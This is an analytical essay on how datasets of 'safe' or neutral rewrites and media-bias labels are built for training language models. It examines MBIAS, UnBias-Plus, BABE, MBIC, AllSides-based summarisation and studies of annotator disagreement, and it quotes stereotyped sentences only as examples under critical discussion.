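| "Women are not as good in STEM fields as men." | "People of all genders can excel in STEM fields." | Reversal |
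| Workers who have mental health problems can't be relied on. | "Mental health conditions do not define work reliability." | Reversal |

The change to the patient's record is good. Doctors still learn that the patient did not take the medicine, but the record no longer includes a judgment that they would see at every later appointment. If the patient has refused treatment many times, a note with the dates would be more useful than "noncompliant".

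The safe version of the sentence on technology is more accurate than the original, since people also use technology to keep in touch. But the writer had argued that technology does harm by making people less social. In the safe version, this becomes "can impact social interactions", which is so weak that hardly anybody would dispute it, and is followed by a point for the other side. An editor who wanted only to tone down the language could have written "Technology is making people less social, and their lives are worse for it."

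The rewrite of the statement about millennials uses attribution, a standard remedy on Wikipedia, but it doesn't specify who holds the view, and it also changes the view. The original says millennials are too sensitive and don't understand work, while "different work ethics" could be praise. "Some people consider millennials too sensitive and unprepared for real work" would have kept the content and shown that it was an opinion.

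The sentence about migrants is a factual claim that could be checked against data on remittances, the money migrants send to their home countries. "Most" is probably too high for migrants in general, so a careful editor might write "Many migrants send part of their earnings to family abroad." The published replacement mentions neither earnings nor sending money, and its phrase "economic diversity" is too vague to check. The original isn't obviously hostile either, since plenty of people would think well of a worker who supports relatives. Training on this pair makes a model more likely to respond to a factual statement about migrants with an unrelated compliment. The pair on younger workers has the same defect, since its replacement avoids the original's comparison.

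Read literally, "People of all genders can excel in STEM fields" is compatible with a claim about averages, but almost any reader would take it as a rejection of the original. There are good reasons to reject the original, which makes a sweeping judgment about half of humanity without evidence, and a company has good reason not to want its model to repeat it. Milder wording would not help much, since "Women tend to perform less well than men in STEM" makes the same claim more politely. An editor can attribute such a sentence to whoever believes it, delete it, or contradict it. The safe versions in the datasets usually contradict it. That is a defensible policy for a chatbot that should not spread stereotypes, but the result isn't neutral, because it supports the opposite view. If a newspaper edited a politician's speech this way, readers would think the politician had defended women in science.

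"Safe version" is therefore a fair name for these texts. The MBIAS paper goes further and calls each one the "neutral counterpart" of a biased expression, which is accurate for the patient's record and perhaps for the technology pair, but not for the others.

The MBIAS paper gives some indication of how often the safe versions change the original claims. GPT-4 compared the safe versions with the originals and found that 78 percent of their claims were faithful to the original text, so 22 percent were not. It also found that 18 percent of the safe versions had lost information. Raza and colleagues borrowed both measures from a toolkit for checking a model's answers against retrieved documents, so the figures are rough, but they suggest that altered claims are common in the dataset.

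Raza and colleagues argue that other ways of making models safe often lose the meaning of a text along with its bias, and that pairs of unsafe and safe texts can teach a model to remove the bias and keep the meaning. Training also takes only about 50 minutes on a single graphics processor. They acknowledge that changing what users wrote raises ethical questions, that nobody can completely remove annotators' subjectivity, and that moderation mistakes can harm minority groups most. In their error analysis, they found that the trained model still sometimes produces biased language or false statements.

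### Agreement on free text

Raza and colleagues report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.78 for the safe versions in the Content Moderation Dataset and call this a strong consensus. The scores for the labels are lower, from 0.62 to 0.74. This is odd, because agreeing on a whole text should be harder than agreeing on whether it is toxic.

Two people who separately rewrite a 100-word post will almost never produce the same text, so kappa would be close to zero if every distinct rewrite counted as its own category. The volunteers must have agreed on something simpler, most likely whether a proposed rewrite was acceptable. If they approved half of the proposals, chance agreement would be 50 percent, and a kappa of 0.78 would mean that two volunteers gave the same verdict 89 percent of the time. If they approved 90 percent, chance agreement would be 82 percent, and they would have to give the same verdict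 96 percent of the time to reach the same kappa.

Either result would be evidence that the volunteers shared an idea of what a safe version looks like, but not that the rewrites were neutral.

BEADs reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.74 for its 8,300 safe versions. This figure raises the same difficulty, and a second one because the reviewers worked from GPT-4's drafts. Two reviewers who both leave a draft unchanged are in full agreement, even if neither would have written it that way.

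### Labels that don't match the definition

The labels in the Content Moderation Dataset are hard to reconcile. Raza and colleagues define bias as content that shows hate, toxicity, offensiveness or discrimination, so every toxic text should also be labelled biased. But the volunteers marked 7,959 texts as mildly or highly toxic and only 5,772 as biased, so at least 2,187 toxic texts were labelled unbiased.

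The volunteers also classified 10,359 texts as unsafe. Even if these include every biased text, the volunteers found 4,587 of them, or 44 percent, unsafe but not biased. Many of those were presumably just rude or gloomy. A model trained on the safe versions would then learn politeness and cheerfulness along with whatever it learns about bias. The harm label doesn't separate these cases, because its lowest value is "low", so harmless and slightly harmful texts get the same label.

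The paper also gives two different sizes for the test set, 4,001 texts and about 6,000. The larger figure matches the sum of 4,001 and the 1,999 texts reserved for development, which researchers normally use to adjust a model or decide when to stop training. If the reported scores cover both sets, they aren't entirely scores on unseen text.

The trained model, SR-LLM, is a version of Meta's Llama fine-tuned on the dataset. The main results are toxicity estimates from two automated tools, made by Google and OpenAI. On Google's tool, the original texts in the test set scored 57.8 and rewrites by the best version of SR-LLM scored 5.5, but the same Llama model without the extra training, given two examples in its prompt, scored 5.6. The volunteers' work made a clear difference on ToxiGen, a separate collection of statements about minority groups, where SR-LLM scored 3.75 and the prompted model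 scored 7.85. On a third collection, SR-LLM was slightly worse, at 6.8 compared with 6.5. Toxicity scores also don't show whether a rewrite preserves the original's meaning or reverses it, and the sentence about all genders excelling in STEM would get a very low score.

### GPT-4 grades its own drafts

In the MBIAS study, GPT-4 drafted the safe versions and later served as the automated judge. The results showed the opposite of the leniency one might expect when a model judges its own text. In this table, MBIAS is the model the researchers made by fine-tuning Mistral, a small open model, on the dataset.

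| Text | Judged biased | Judged toxic | Kept the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 32.2% | 40.1% | n/a |
| Safe version (gold label) | 17.4% | 14.5% | 82.4% |
| Mistral with two examples, no training | 6.6% | 4.5% | 82.3% |
| MBIAS | 9.5% | 8.7% | 88.5% |

GPT-4 found bias in more than a sixth of the safe versions, which the dataset treats as correct. Only 6.6 percent of Mistral's outputs were biased before it was trained on the safe versions, compared with 9.5 percent afterward. The training did help Mistral's rewrites keep more information.

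The safe versions kept no more information than untrained Mistral's rewrites did, so it seems unlikely that the volunteers brought back some of the bias by restoring content that GPT-4's drafts had removed. The safe versions may really have been worse, or GPT-4 may have been a poor judge of bias. The second is plausible because GPT-4 found no bias in two-thirds of the originals, although Raza and colleagues had selected them as texts with various kinds of bias. The paper's figures aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. A panel of people who had not worked on the dataset could have graded the safe versions and the outputs side by side without knowing which was which.

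Three human evaluators rated 200 of the trained model's outputs on a scale from 1 to 5, and the published examples suggest that they were lenient. One post said that nobody cares what the United States thinks "as long as the US has a seven-year-old as its President". The model's version said the country has "a young leader", which treats an insult about immaturity as a statement of age. The evaluators gave it 4.4 for neutrality and 4.3 for keeping the content. Another post said that women just aren't good at science. The model changed this to say that women "may face challenges" in science and emphasized their significant contributions. The evaluators gave that version 4.9 for keeping the content.

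### Who wrote the rewrites for UnBias-Plus

*UnBias-Plus* describes the Vector Institute's 2026 tool, which marks biased phrases in a text, explains each one and suggests a neutral replacement. The paper describes the models' training data only as a "purpose-built annotated dataset". The institute's *FAQ* adds that the data consists of English news articles with labels from experts and "human-written neutral rewrites".

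Other evidence suggests that language models helped produce the rewrites. One batch of training articles comes from what the developers call a "regenerated version" of VLDBench, the institute's earlier dataset on disinformation. "Regenerated" would normally mean that a model produced at least part of it anew. The Vector Institute says that VLDBench itself was annotated with GPT-4o's help and human review. The *FAQ* also mentions "multiple human-in-the-loop iterations". The Vector Institute's *Neutralizing Bias in AI* uses that phrase about an earlier tool, UnBIAS, for which AI did the labelling and people ranked and evaluated the output. None of this proves that a model wrote the rewrites, since "regenerated" might refer only to the labels. Most likely, a model drafted them and people corrected the drafts, as was done for MBIAS.

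Whoever wrote the safe versions had to meet a narrower standard than "positive" or "inclusive". According to Vector Institute's *How it works*, the tool looks for seven types of bias, including loaded language, false generalizations and sensationalism. It should change only the phrases it has flagged, preserve all factual content, and leave names, numbers, places and quotes as they are. This is close to what Wikipedia's editors do with loaded wording.

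The training rewrites don't always keep to it. One article reports that Robert Wilkie, a former Veterans Affairs secretary, called cease-fire talks "another election-year gambit". The rewrite keeps the quotation marks but changes the words inside them to "a political strategy during an election year", which Wilkie did not say. In another article, a liberal filmmaker posed as a conservative supporter to question Supreme Court justices. The rewrite deletes both "liberal" and "conservative", so the reader can no longer tell what the deception was. A third rewrite changes "former unsuccessful mayoral candidate" to "former mayoral candidate". According to the note attached to that change, "unsuccessful" is factual but its framing is negative, so some of the older preference for positive text has survived.

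The institute's own demonstrations have similar problems. Vector Institute's *What it does* includes a sentence claiming that a senator's "reckless tax scheme will devastate working families" and that "everyone knows the opposition always caves". In the rewrite, the plan will "significantly affect" working families, which could as easily mean that they gain from it. The tool also replaces the exaggeration "everyone knows" with an invented source, "commentators have noted". The tool's home page shows the sentence "The committee described the applicant as bossy" with the last word changed to "authoritative". "Bossy" may well be unfair, particularly if the applicant is a woman, but the sentence reports what a committee said, and an applicant who wanted to complain of unfair treatment would need the original word.

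### How well the tool does

To test the tool, its developers took 175 biased and 175 unbiased sentences from BABE, a set of news sentences that trained annotators had labelled for bias. GPT-4o mini scored the bias of each original and each rewrite from 0 to 5. The Vector Institute gives the formula:

bias reduction = (bias of original − bias of rewrite) / bias of original

The smaller model achieved a reduction of 57.5 percent and the larger one 60.6 percent. The larger model's average drop was 1.94 points, which implies that a typical sentence went from a little over 3 to about 1.3. GPT-4o mini also rated how well the rewrites preserved the meaning, and both models scored slightly above 4 out of 5. Their rewrites scored only about 3.1 when compared with reference rewrites, which the institute describes as human.

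The tool's handling of unbiased sentences is a bigger concern. For these sentences, a score of 5 means that the model classified the sentence as unbiased and left it alone, and a 2 means that it labelled the sentence biased. The smaller model averaged 3.44 and the larger one 4.16. If every sentence scored either 5 or 2, the smaller model wrongly flagged about 52 percent of the unbiased sentences and the larger one about 28 percent. The institute has since compared ten versions. Six of them flag unbiased text more than half the time, and none has a bias reduction above 60.6 percent.

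"Wrongly" here means contrary to the labels of BABE's annotators, who may have missed some bias. The developers describe the tool as an aid for people who review text, not a final authority on neutrality, because the same phrase can be read differently in different communities. They also warn that small models may fail to detect subtle framing.

An editor who uses the tool that way can restore Wilkie's words or delete the imaginary commentators. But the Vector Institute also recommends that AI developers use UnBias-Plus to screen source text, so they can train or fine-tune models on "sanitized data". Developers who do this at scale are unlikely to read each rewrite, so an altered quotation would enter the next model's training data as ordinary news.

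## Students, crowdworkers and experts who label news as biased

BABE, the dataset that supplied the Vector Institute's test sentences, contains sentences labeled biased or not biased, but no neutral rewrites. The labels still set a standard of neutrality, because a sentence counts as neutral if the annotators did not judge it biased. Developers train bias detectors on these labels, and some then use the detectors to decide whether a rewritten article is neutral enough.

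### Two readers who talk until they agree

*In Plain Sight* (Fan, White and colleagues, 2019) introduced BASIL, a dataset covering 100 news events of the 2010s, with one article per event from each of Fox News, The New York Times and the Huffington Post. Two annotators read all three articles on each event without knowing which outlet had published which. They marked every passage that might sway a reader's feelings about the main people in the story, through either loaded wording or "informational bias", meaning tangential or speculative content that slants the coverage. They then compared their annotations and agreed on final labels. Of the 1,727 passages they marked, 72 percent were informational, so an editor who replaced every loaded word would leave most of the bias in place.

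At first the two annotators seldom marked the same passages. On F1, a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1, they scored 0.34 for informational bias and 0.14 for loaded wording. Each annotator's own marks matched the gold labels much better, at 0.70 and 0.56, and Fan and colleagues credit the discussions. But the gold labels came from the same two people, so some resemblance is inevitable. Suppose the annotators had skipped the discussion and pooled everything either of them had marked. If both marked equally many passages and f is their original overlap, each would match the pooled set with

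F1 = 2 / (3 − f)

That gives 0.75 for informational bias and 0.70 for loaded wording, which is better than the scores after discussion.

The content of the discussions is more convincing. Annotators sometimes treated the mention of a policy they disliked as negative coverage of the politician who supported it. In the paper's example, a liberal annotator sees bias against a politician in a mention of the politician's support for an anti-abortion law. A supporter of the law might read the same detail as favorable. Discussion can correct such a mistake if the other annotator disagrees, but two liberals might never have raised it. Only three people annotated BASIL, and one of them worked on 261 of the 300 articles.

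Annotators also disagreed about which details were relevant background. They usually accepted a detail as relevant if either of the other two articles on the event included it. This is practical, but it lets three American outlets define what belongs in a neutral story. A fact that only one of them reported looks like a sign of bias, even if the other two should have reported it.

### Ten strangers and a vote

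To get the judgment of a broader public for *MBIC*, Spinde, Rudnitckaia and colleagues (2021) hired 784 crowdworkers in the United States and had ten of them judge each of 1,700 news sentences. The workers, who were told to leave their personal preferences aside, marked the biased words and then labeled the whole sentence biased or impartial. Each sentence got the label that more than half of its workers chose, and the 149 sentences without a majority got no label.

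Agreement among the workers, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.21. If about half of the individual answers were "biased", two workers picked at random agreed roughly 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for coin tosses. Workers with similar politics agreed more, especially liberals, who also outnumbered conservatives and centrists. If six liberals and four conservatives label sentences by majority vote, a sentence that only the conservatives find slanted is labeled impartial, while one that only the liberals find slanted is labeled biased, even when every worker answers honestly.

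The workers also earned a small bonus for each word they marked that someone else had marked too, and paid a small penalty for each word that no one else had. The researchers wanted to keep people attentive and stop them from marking everything. But the scheme also rewarded workers for guessing what others would object to, and penalized them for marking a slant that the rest had missed.

### Master's students as experts

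Timo Spinde, who was first author on the MBIC paper, concluded in *An Interdisciplinary Approach for the Automated Detection and Visualization of Media Bias* (2021) that crowdworkers struggle with the concept of media bias even with detailed instructions. Spinde, Plank and colleagues described the next dataset, BABE ("Bias Annotations By Experts"), in *Neural Media Bias Detection Using Distant Supervision With BABE* (2022).

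The experts were master's students in data science, computer science, psychology and intercultural communication, with grades in the top fifth. The researchers defined an expert as someone with at least six months' experience of media bias and enough training to recognize biased wording, distinguish it from merely polarizing language, and take a politically neutral viewpoint. They acknowledged in a footnote that nobody can guarantee a neutral viewpoint, but assumed that experts can largely put their politics aside.

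The students worked from detailed guidelines, which they and the researchers revised several times. During the first three weeks, each student handed in labels and discussed them at a weekly group meeting. The researchers kept only labels that the students could explain, and threw out one annotator's work because it didn't meet this requirement. The whole effort cost about €10,000.

Eight students labelled the same 1,700 sentences as the MBIC crowdworkers, with these results:

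| | Crowdworkers | Trained students |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences labelled biased | 59.9% | 43.9% |
| Sentences labelled not biased | 31.4% | 47.1% |
| No majority | 8.8% | 9.1% |
| Words marked as biased | 3,283 | 1,530 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.21 | 0.39 |

Five of the students then labelled another 2,000 sentences, and their alpha over all 3,700 was 0.40. This was nearly double the earlier figure but well below 0.61, the conventional threshold for "substantial" agreement.

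The students also labeled as neutral at least 267 sentences that the crowdworkers had not. A developer who switched from the crowdworkers' labels to the students' would get a more permissive detector from the same text.

### Finding bias or learning a convention

Training may have helped the students recognize bias, or it may have taught them to apply the same standard as their colleagues. Agreement would rise in either case. The students held weekly discussions and had to give reasons for their labels, and one who couldn't was removed, all of which make a group more uniform.

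In a 2024 competition described in *The FIGNEWS Shared Task on News Media Narratives* (Zaghouani, Jarrar and colleagues, 2024), 85 annotators in sixteen research teams labelled Facebook posts about the war in Gaza as unbiased, biased against Israel, biased against Palestine and so on. Each team wrote its own guidelines. Annotators agreed more with their teammates than with other teams, by an average of 22.6 points on a kappa scale where 100 is full agreement. Agreement within the most unified team reached 79. The gap suggests that much of what annotators learned was their own team's convention, because well-trained teams should have arrived at similar labels if training mainly made people better at spotting bias.

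The team with the third-highest agreement, a kappa of 61, drew on master's students in law and information technology at Birzeit University in the West Bank. According to *Sina at FigNews 2024* (2024), they had extensive training to ensure fair judgments. Their agreement could come from the training, a shared view of the war, or both, as it could in a team of Israeli law students, and kappa doesn't show which.

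There is some evidence that bias labels are more than convention. Spinde, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Media Literacy*, had 470 people rate 23 sentences from BABE and then another 23. Some participants saw highlighting on the sentences in the first set that BABE's annotators had labelled biased. These participants matched BABE's labels on the second set, which had no highlighting, somewhat better than a control group did. This shows only that people can learn BABE's standard, because BABE's labels also defined the correct answers. But the control group, which never saw a label, also matched BABE's labels better on the second set than on the first. Since nobody had taught them the standard, they were presumably responding to something in the text, unless the second set was easier.

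Training probably does some of both. Almost anyone can learn to recognize a sentence about "the evils of wealth inequality" as biased, but the group decides how much milder a phrase must be to count as neutral.

### Partisans watching the same news

In September 1982, Lebanese Christian militiamen killed civilians in two Beirut refugee camps, after Israeli troops had moved into that part of the city. Vallone, Ross and Lepper (1985), in *The Hostile Media Phenomenon*, showed 144 Stanford students the same 36 minutes of American network news about the massacre. Sixty-eight were generally pro-Israeli, 27 were pro-Arab, and 49 had mixed or neutral feelings. The students rated the coverage from 1 (strongly biased against Israel) to 9 (strongly biased in its favor), with 5 as fair.

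Pro-Israeli students gave an average of 2.9 and pro-Arab students 6.7. Each side thought the same broadcasts favored the other, a tendency now known as the hostile media effect. Part of the reason was that the two groups had different standards. Someone who believes the facts overwhelmingly support one side will find an even-handed report unfair. The groups also disagreed about what they had watched. Pro-Arab students reported that 42 percent of the references to Israel were favorable and 26 percent unfavorable, while pro-Israeli students put the figures at 16 and 57 percent. The gap in perceived bias remained after the researchers adjusted for these differences in what students reported seeing, so both causes seem to have contributed.

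Choosing well-informed annotators may not avoid the problem, because on both sides, the students who considered themselves more knowledgeable about the conflict saw more bias against their own side. (BABE's students had studied media bias, which is different from knowing the subject of an article.) Neutral annotators aren't a safe choice either. The neutral students' average was 3.8, closer to the pro-Israeli side, but Vallone and colleagues warn against treating them as referees. American opinion generally favored Israel, so "neutral" students may have leaned that way without realizing it, and the better-informed neutral students gave ratings midway between those of the two sides.

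The effect depends on people caring about the topic. In an earlier study, conducted after the 1980 election, the researchers showed supporters of Jimmy Carter and Ronald Reagan articles about the race and found no general tendency to see hostile bias. Few of those participants felt strongly about either candidate. A dataset builder may therefore get more consistent labels from people with mild views on a topic, but these people can also miss what offends those with strong views.

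Partisans may also overlook bias that suits them. In *Visual Indicators to Increase the Detection of Linguistic Media Bias*, released in July 2026, Hinterreiter and colleagues had 214 Americans read short news statements about Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Most participants had a visual aid, such as highlighting on the biased words. The participants then read six statements about abortion without any aid and clicked on the words they considered biased.

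Liberals and conservatives were both worse at telling biased words from unbiased ones when a statement matched their politics. The decline was nearly 0.4 on a standardized scale, slightly larger than the gain from practising with highlighted words. On F1, the study's other measure, the decline was clear only for liberals. The evidence is also limited because the study used only six statements, balanced among left, center and right, which presumably leaves two for each.

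The correct answers came from three researchers with experience of labelling bias, whose agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.47. They agreed at once on 119 biased words and settled another 97 by discussion. All three marked "grappling" in a sentence about abortion opponents "grappling with" whether a legal victory had led to political defeat. Many newspaper editors would leave that word in. The paper acknowledges that researchers have political views too. If people tend to miss bias that suits their own views, these three may also have missed some.

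### Changing only the definition

Annotators may also disagree because they have different ideas of what "bias" means. Wessel, Spinde and colleagues isolated this factor in an experiment reported in *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection* (August 2026). They recruited 354 people in the United States, roughly matched to the population in age, gender and politics. Each participant read six of 300 news articles and rated each one for four types of bias on a scale from 1 to 6, producing 8,496 ratings.

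For each type of bias, the researchers wrote three definitions from different research traditions, each in a short and a long version. Each participant received one of these six texts at random. Four language models also rated every article under every definition. The table gives the largest difference in average rating between any two of the three definitions, and the alpha among people who rated the same article under the same definition.

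| Type of bias | The three definitions | Gap, people | Gap, GPT-4o | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic | Loaded word choice; grammar that hides who acted; demeaning labels | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.17 |
| Gender | Who appears as an expert; stereotypes; irrelevant personal detail | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.11 |
| Political | Praise and blame; choice of issues; interpretation of events | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.56 |
| Context | Omitted facts; unequal treatment of sources; needless emotional detail | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.18 |

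The choice of definition had a statistically significant effect on ratings for all four types of bias. For linguistic bias, the average rating was 3.77 when the definition was about word choice, 3.40 when it was about grammar and 2.97 when it was about demeaning labels. Longer explanations changed the ratings significantly only for linguistic bias, and by much less than the choice of definition did. People given the same definition still often disagreed, so a definition changes the average rating but doesn't produce a stable label for each article.

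The effect of participants' political orientation was within 0.10 points of zero. Wessel and colleagues conclude that the concept in a definition matters more than the politics of the person applying it. That fairly summarizes their ratings, but it doesn't refute the hostile media effect. The articles came from left, center and right outlets, so if liberals see extra bias in the right-wing articles and conservatives in the left-wing ones, the two tendencies cancel out in an overall average. The Beirut and abortion studies instead compared how people judged material that suited or opposed their views. Also, if the 0.10 limit applies to each step of Wessel and colleagues' eight-point political scale, the most liberal and most conservative participants could still differ by up to 0.7 points.

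The effect of definitions was also modest. They explained about 4 percent of the variation in ratings of linguistic bias and about 1 percent or less of the variation for the other types.

A definition can still settle a dispute before annotators start work. The long definition of demeaning labels uses "Illegals continue to flood across the border" as an example of a biased sentence, and its neutral version begins with "Undocumented immigrants". An annotator who followed this definition would have to accept "undocumented", a term the Associated Press had rejected.

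Wessel and colleagues trained no detectors, so the effect of the definitions on detectors is an inference. The best detector trained on BABE reached an F1 of 0.80 against the students' majority votes, which measures how well it reproduces the students' judgments. Suppose a developer averages the ratings from the experiment and labels an article linguistically biased if it scores above 3.5, the middle of the scale. The typical article would be labeled biased under the word-choice definition but not under either of the others. A detector trained on the word-choice labels would disagree about the typical article with one trained on either other set, yet both could score well on their own test sets. For three of the four types of bias, the definition made the most difference to articles rated near the middle of the scale, and an editor would most want a detector's help with those articles.

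Using language models as annotators would probably make the problem worse. When the definition changed, their ratings generally shifted 1.3 to 4 times as much as people's, while their stated confidence hardly changed. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with each other far more than with the human participants, so a developer who checked one against the other could mistake a shared tendency for accuracy.

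### Newspapers judged by their readers

The datasets described so far mostly assume the American contest between liberals and conservatives. *DpgMedia2019* (Yeh, Loni and colleagues, 2019) labelled articles from eleven Dutch newspapers by two methods, both relying on subscribers.

The first method gave one label to everything a newspaper published. Subscribers placed themselves on a scale from −2 (extreme left) to 2 (extreme right), and their average became the newspaper's score. The researchers classified De Volkskrant (−0.64), Trouw (−0.54) and Het Parool (−0.43) as partisan, and Algemeen Dagblad (0.03) and seven regional papers as non-partisan. The method therefore labelled 52,873 articles partisan based on the politics of the newspapers' subscribers. A newspaper with equal numbers of far-left and far-right subscribers would average zero and count as non-partisan.

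The BABE researchers used a similar shortcut to get extra training data for their detector. They treated 45,605 headlines from partisan outlets as biased and 83,143 from outlets with high journalistic standards as neutral. Adding this data raised the detector's F1 from 0.79 to 0.80.

In the second Dutch method, subscribers rated individual articles. They judged 27 percent of the articles from de Volkskrant partisan, compared with 24 percent of those from Algemeen Dagblad, although the first method had put the two papers in opposite classes. Agreement among the subscribers was low, with an alpha of 0.14. The researchers then removed annotators who rarely gave a meaningful explanation and articles with too few ratings. They chose the cutoff for removing annotators by looking at the alpha it would produce, so agreement helped determine whose labels counted. These removals raised alpha only to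 0.18.

Nearly half of the annotators placed themselves on the left and 19 percent on the right. When they saw bias, they more often thought it favored the left than the right, the opposite of what we would expect from the hostile media effect. Perhaps people are less defensive about a newspaper they have chosen to pay for. The annotators also described the slant as "progressive" more often than "left", so a detector with only left and right labels would miss a distinction that mattered to Dutch readers.

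### "Terrorist" and "occupation"

Bias labels for texts about the war in Gaza have to specify which side a text is biased against. In *Bridging Human and Model Perspectives*, Banik, Rahman and colleagues (2025) reused the roughly 15,000 posts from the 2024 competition. Three researchers labelled the posts independently, then resolved their differences in discussion and met weekly about the hard cases. Their kappas of 0.65 to 0.68 were far higher than BABE's alpha, but the three were colleagues working from one set of guidelines.

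Under those guidelines, a text that refers to Palestinians as terrorists can count as biased against Palestine, and one that uses "Zionist" or "occupation" can count as biased against Israel. In their examples, a headline about President Biden's response to a "Hamas Terrorist Attack" is biased against Palestine because it gives no context for Palestinian grievances, and a report that Israeli gunboats had broken the truce and bombed the coast is biased against Israel because it doesn't mention Israel's security concerns.

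The rulings treat both sides alike by discouraging the terms each prefers. But many governments list Hamas as a terrorist organization, and the International Court of Justice refers to the Palestinian territories as occupied, so a reader on either side could object that the guidelines treat an accurate word as biased. The guidelines also require context, which is hard to fit in a one-line headline.

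After fine-tuning on the labels, RoBERTa, a small language model, matched them 77 percent of the time. GPT-5, which had no training on them, matched them 55 percent of the time in a separate comparison. The difference doesn't show that RoBERTa is better at recognizing bias, since its training gave it the chance to learn the three researchers' rules.

Banik and colleagues criticize RoBERTa for reacting to words such as "terrorist" and "occupation" regardless of context, and for treating quotations as the author's own opinion. These are faults in a detector, but RoBERTa may have learned them from its training labels. One of the guidelines' examples of bias against Israel is a post that quotes a Hamas leader by name, and the reason given is that the post uses the words "aggression" and "occupation".

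## Journalists' summaries and style guides as the standard

A detector trained on bias labels can flag a sentence but can't write a better one. A developer who wants a model to do that needs examples written by people, and journalists write and edit a great deal of prose. Their norms reach language models in two ways. Researchers have trained models to reproduce news summaries by the staff of AllSides, a company that compares coverage from the American left, center and right. Newsrooms also set rules for disputed words in their style guides, and articles that follow those rules can end up in training data.

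### How AllSides finds the center

AllSides publishes "Headline Roundups", which usually combine a short summary with three articles on the same story, one each from the left, center and right. According to AllSides (2026), a small team with members from all three political perspectives picks the stories and writes the summaries. The team typically doesn't check facts or decide who is right.

Researchers who use these summaries call them "expert-written". *Bias Busters* (2025), a Columbia Journalism Review report, opens with a staff meeting where people introduced themselves by city and political bias. Editor in chief Henry Brechter was one of the few with a journalism degree, and another editor said the team's strength came from being "a bunch of normies". The staff's expertise comes from practice in comparing coverage and arguing with colleagues who disagree.

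AllSides decides which outlets count as left or right by rating them. In its main method, the Editorial Review, six to nine panelists read an outlet's work separately, discuss it, and then each give it a number from −6 (far left) to +6 (far right). The panel has equal numbers from the left, center and right. AllSides averages the numbers within each group and then averages the groups:

rating = (left panelists' mean + center panelists' mean + right panelists' mean) / 3

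AllSides classes ratings between −1 and +1 as Center, those from −1 to just above −3 as Lean Left, and those of −3 or below as Left, with the same cutoffs on the right. When a panel reviewed the Associated Press in May 2026, the two left-leaning members gave it −2.5 and −2.2, the two right-leaning members both gave it −3.0, and one of the two Center members gave it −4.2. AllSides' *Associated Press* reports a result of −2.98, which implies that the other Center member gave about −3.0. Combining this result with earlier reviews moved the AP's rating from −3.02 to −2.93, and so from Left to Lean Left.

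Each group has a third of the weight, so liberals can't outvote conservatives by being more numerous, as they could among MBIC's crowdworkers. But a panelist who identifies as Center is not necessarily in the middle on every question, and in this case a Center member was the harshest. AllSides uses no formal rubric because it believes fixed weights add their own bias. For example, it says, a bland photo would lower the bias score of an article with a wildly slanted headline. It also says there is no "accurate" measure of media bias, only the judgment of people across the spectrum.

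Some evidence suggests that such people accept AllSides' own writing. In a survey by AllSides (2025), 458 people rated 12 items from its site without knowing the source. The average was −0.42 on a scale from −9 (left) to +9 (right), and every political group's average fell within the Center range. Few of the newspapers in the datasets discussed so far could match that. But AllSides recruits at least some participants through its own website, and 12 items is a small sample. Participants in the same survey rated the opinion section of The Wall Street Journal −2.76, or Lean Left, although AllSides rates it Lean Right. Perhaps they saw several conservative attacks on President Trump and took them for liberal ones.

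### Training a model to write like AllSides

In *NeuS*, Lee, Bang and colleagues (2022) collected 3,564 roundups with one article from each side and treated the AllSides summary as the neutral version. They fine-tuned BART, a small language model, to produce the summary from the three articles, using the same kind of loss as the "safe version" models described earlier. They shuffled the articles so that the model could not learn to rely on their order, for example by copying whichever came first.

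Lee and colleagues' best system, NeuS-Title, writes a neutral headline before the summary. The researchers had noticed that headlines are a good guide to an article's slant. After a fatal shooting in Portland, for instance, a left-leaning outlet's headline referred to a "suspect" in the killing of a "right-wing protester", while a right-leaning outlet's referred to an "Antifa-supporting gunman" and a "victim".

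One roundup covers the day in 2019 when House Democrats requested documents from 81 people and organizations close to President Trump. The left-leaning article described a wide-ranging inquiry into suspected corruption, obstruction of justice and "other abuses of power". The right-leaning one described Democrats as "desperate to take down" Trump and called the earlier Russia investigation a waste of money. AllSides wrote that House Democrats had launched "a broad probe" and were looking into Trump's business dealings, interactions with Russia and possible obstruction of justice.

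This summary has no insults and reports the main event accurately, but it includes the Democrats' reasons for investigating and omits the Republican objection that the investigation was a partisan waste of money. An editor could have added "Republicans called the inquiry politically motivated", attributing the opinion as Wikipedia does. AllSides' readers could find the objection in the article next to the summary, but a model trained to produce the summary learns to leave the objection out.

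The entire summary from BART without the headline step was that the Russia probe was "ineffective and, quite frankly, a waste of time and taxpayer money", a line copied from the right-leaning article. NeuS-Title's summary had a much better tone but attributed the request to the House intelligence committee instead of the judiciary committee.

### Scores that reward likeness

Lee and colleagues used ROUGE and BLEU, the word-matching scores described earlier, to measure how much of the AllSides summary a model had recovered. They acknowledge that a good ROUGE score doesn't make a summary neutral. LexRank, a program that only picks out existing sentences, had a higher ROUGE recall than NeuS-Title, yet in the example above it picked the sentences about "desperate" Democrats.

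They therefore added a measure of emotional language, based on a dictionary in which people had rated words for valence (how pleasant they are) and arousal (how intense). The calculation discards every word that also occurs in the AllSides summary, keeps the remaining words with a valence above 0.65 or below 0.35, and adds up their arousal ratings:

arousal score = Σ arousal(word), over strongly pleasant or unpleasant words that AllSides did not use

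A lower score is supposed to mean less bias. The score ignores words that AllSides used, which is reasonable because a fair report of a riot needs the word "riot". But this also means that the AllSides summary would score exactly zero whatever it contained. If AllSides had called the document request an "assault" on the administration, a model could have repeated "assault" without penalty, and only a model that chose some other strong word would have been penalized. The score measures emotional language beyond what AllSides used, so it can't detect bias in AllSides' own wording.

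| Text | Arousal score | Share of AllSides' words included |
|---|---|---|
| Source articles | 10.40 | 56.6% |
| Pegasus, trained on other news summaries | 7.51 | 44.4% |
| LexRank | 4.76 | 39.1% |
| BART, trained on AllSides summaries | 2.85 | 35.1% |
| NeuS-Title | 2.53 | 36.1% |

The arousal score is a sum, not an average, so longer texts tend to score higher. In one published example, the AllSides summary has 23 words and the Pegasus version more than 150. Lee and colleagues suggest that models like Pegasus scored badly because they invented politically charged material, and they give examples, including made-up Trump quotations. Length probably accounts for some of the difference too. A model can also lower its score by omitting one side's strongly worded complaint.

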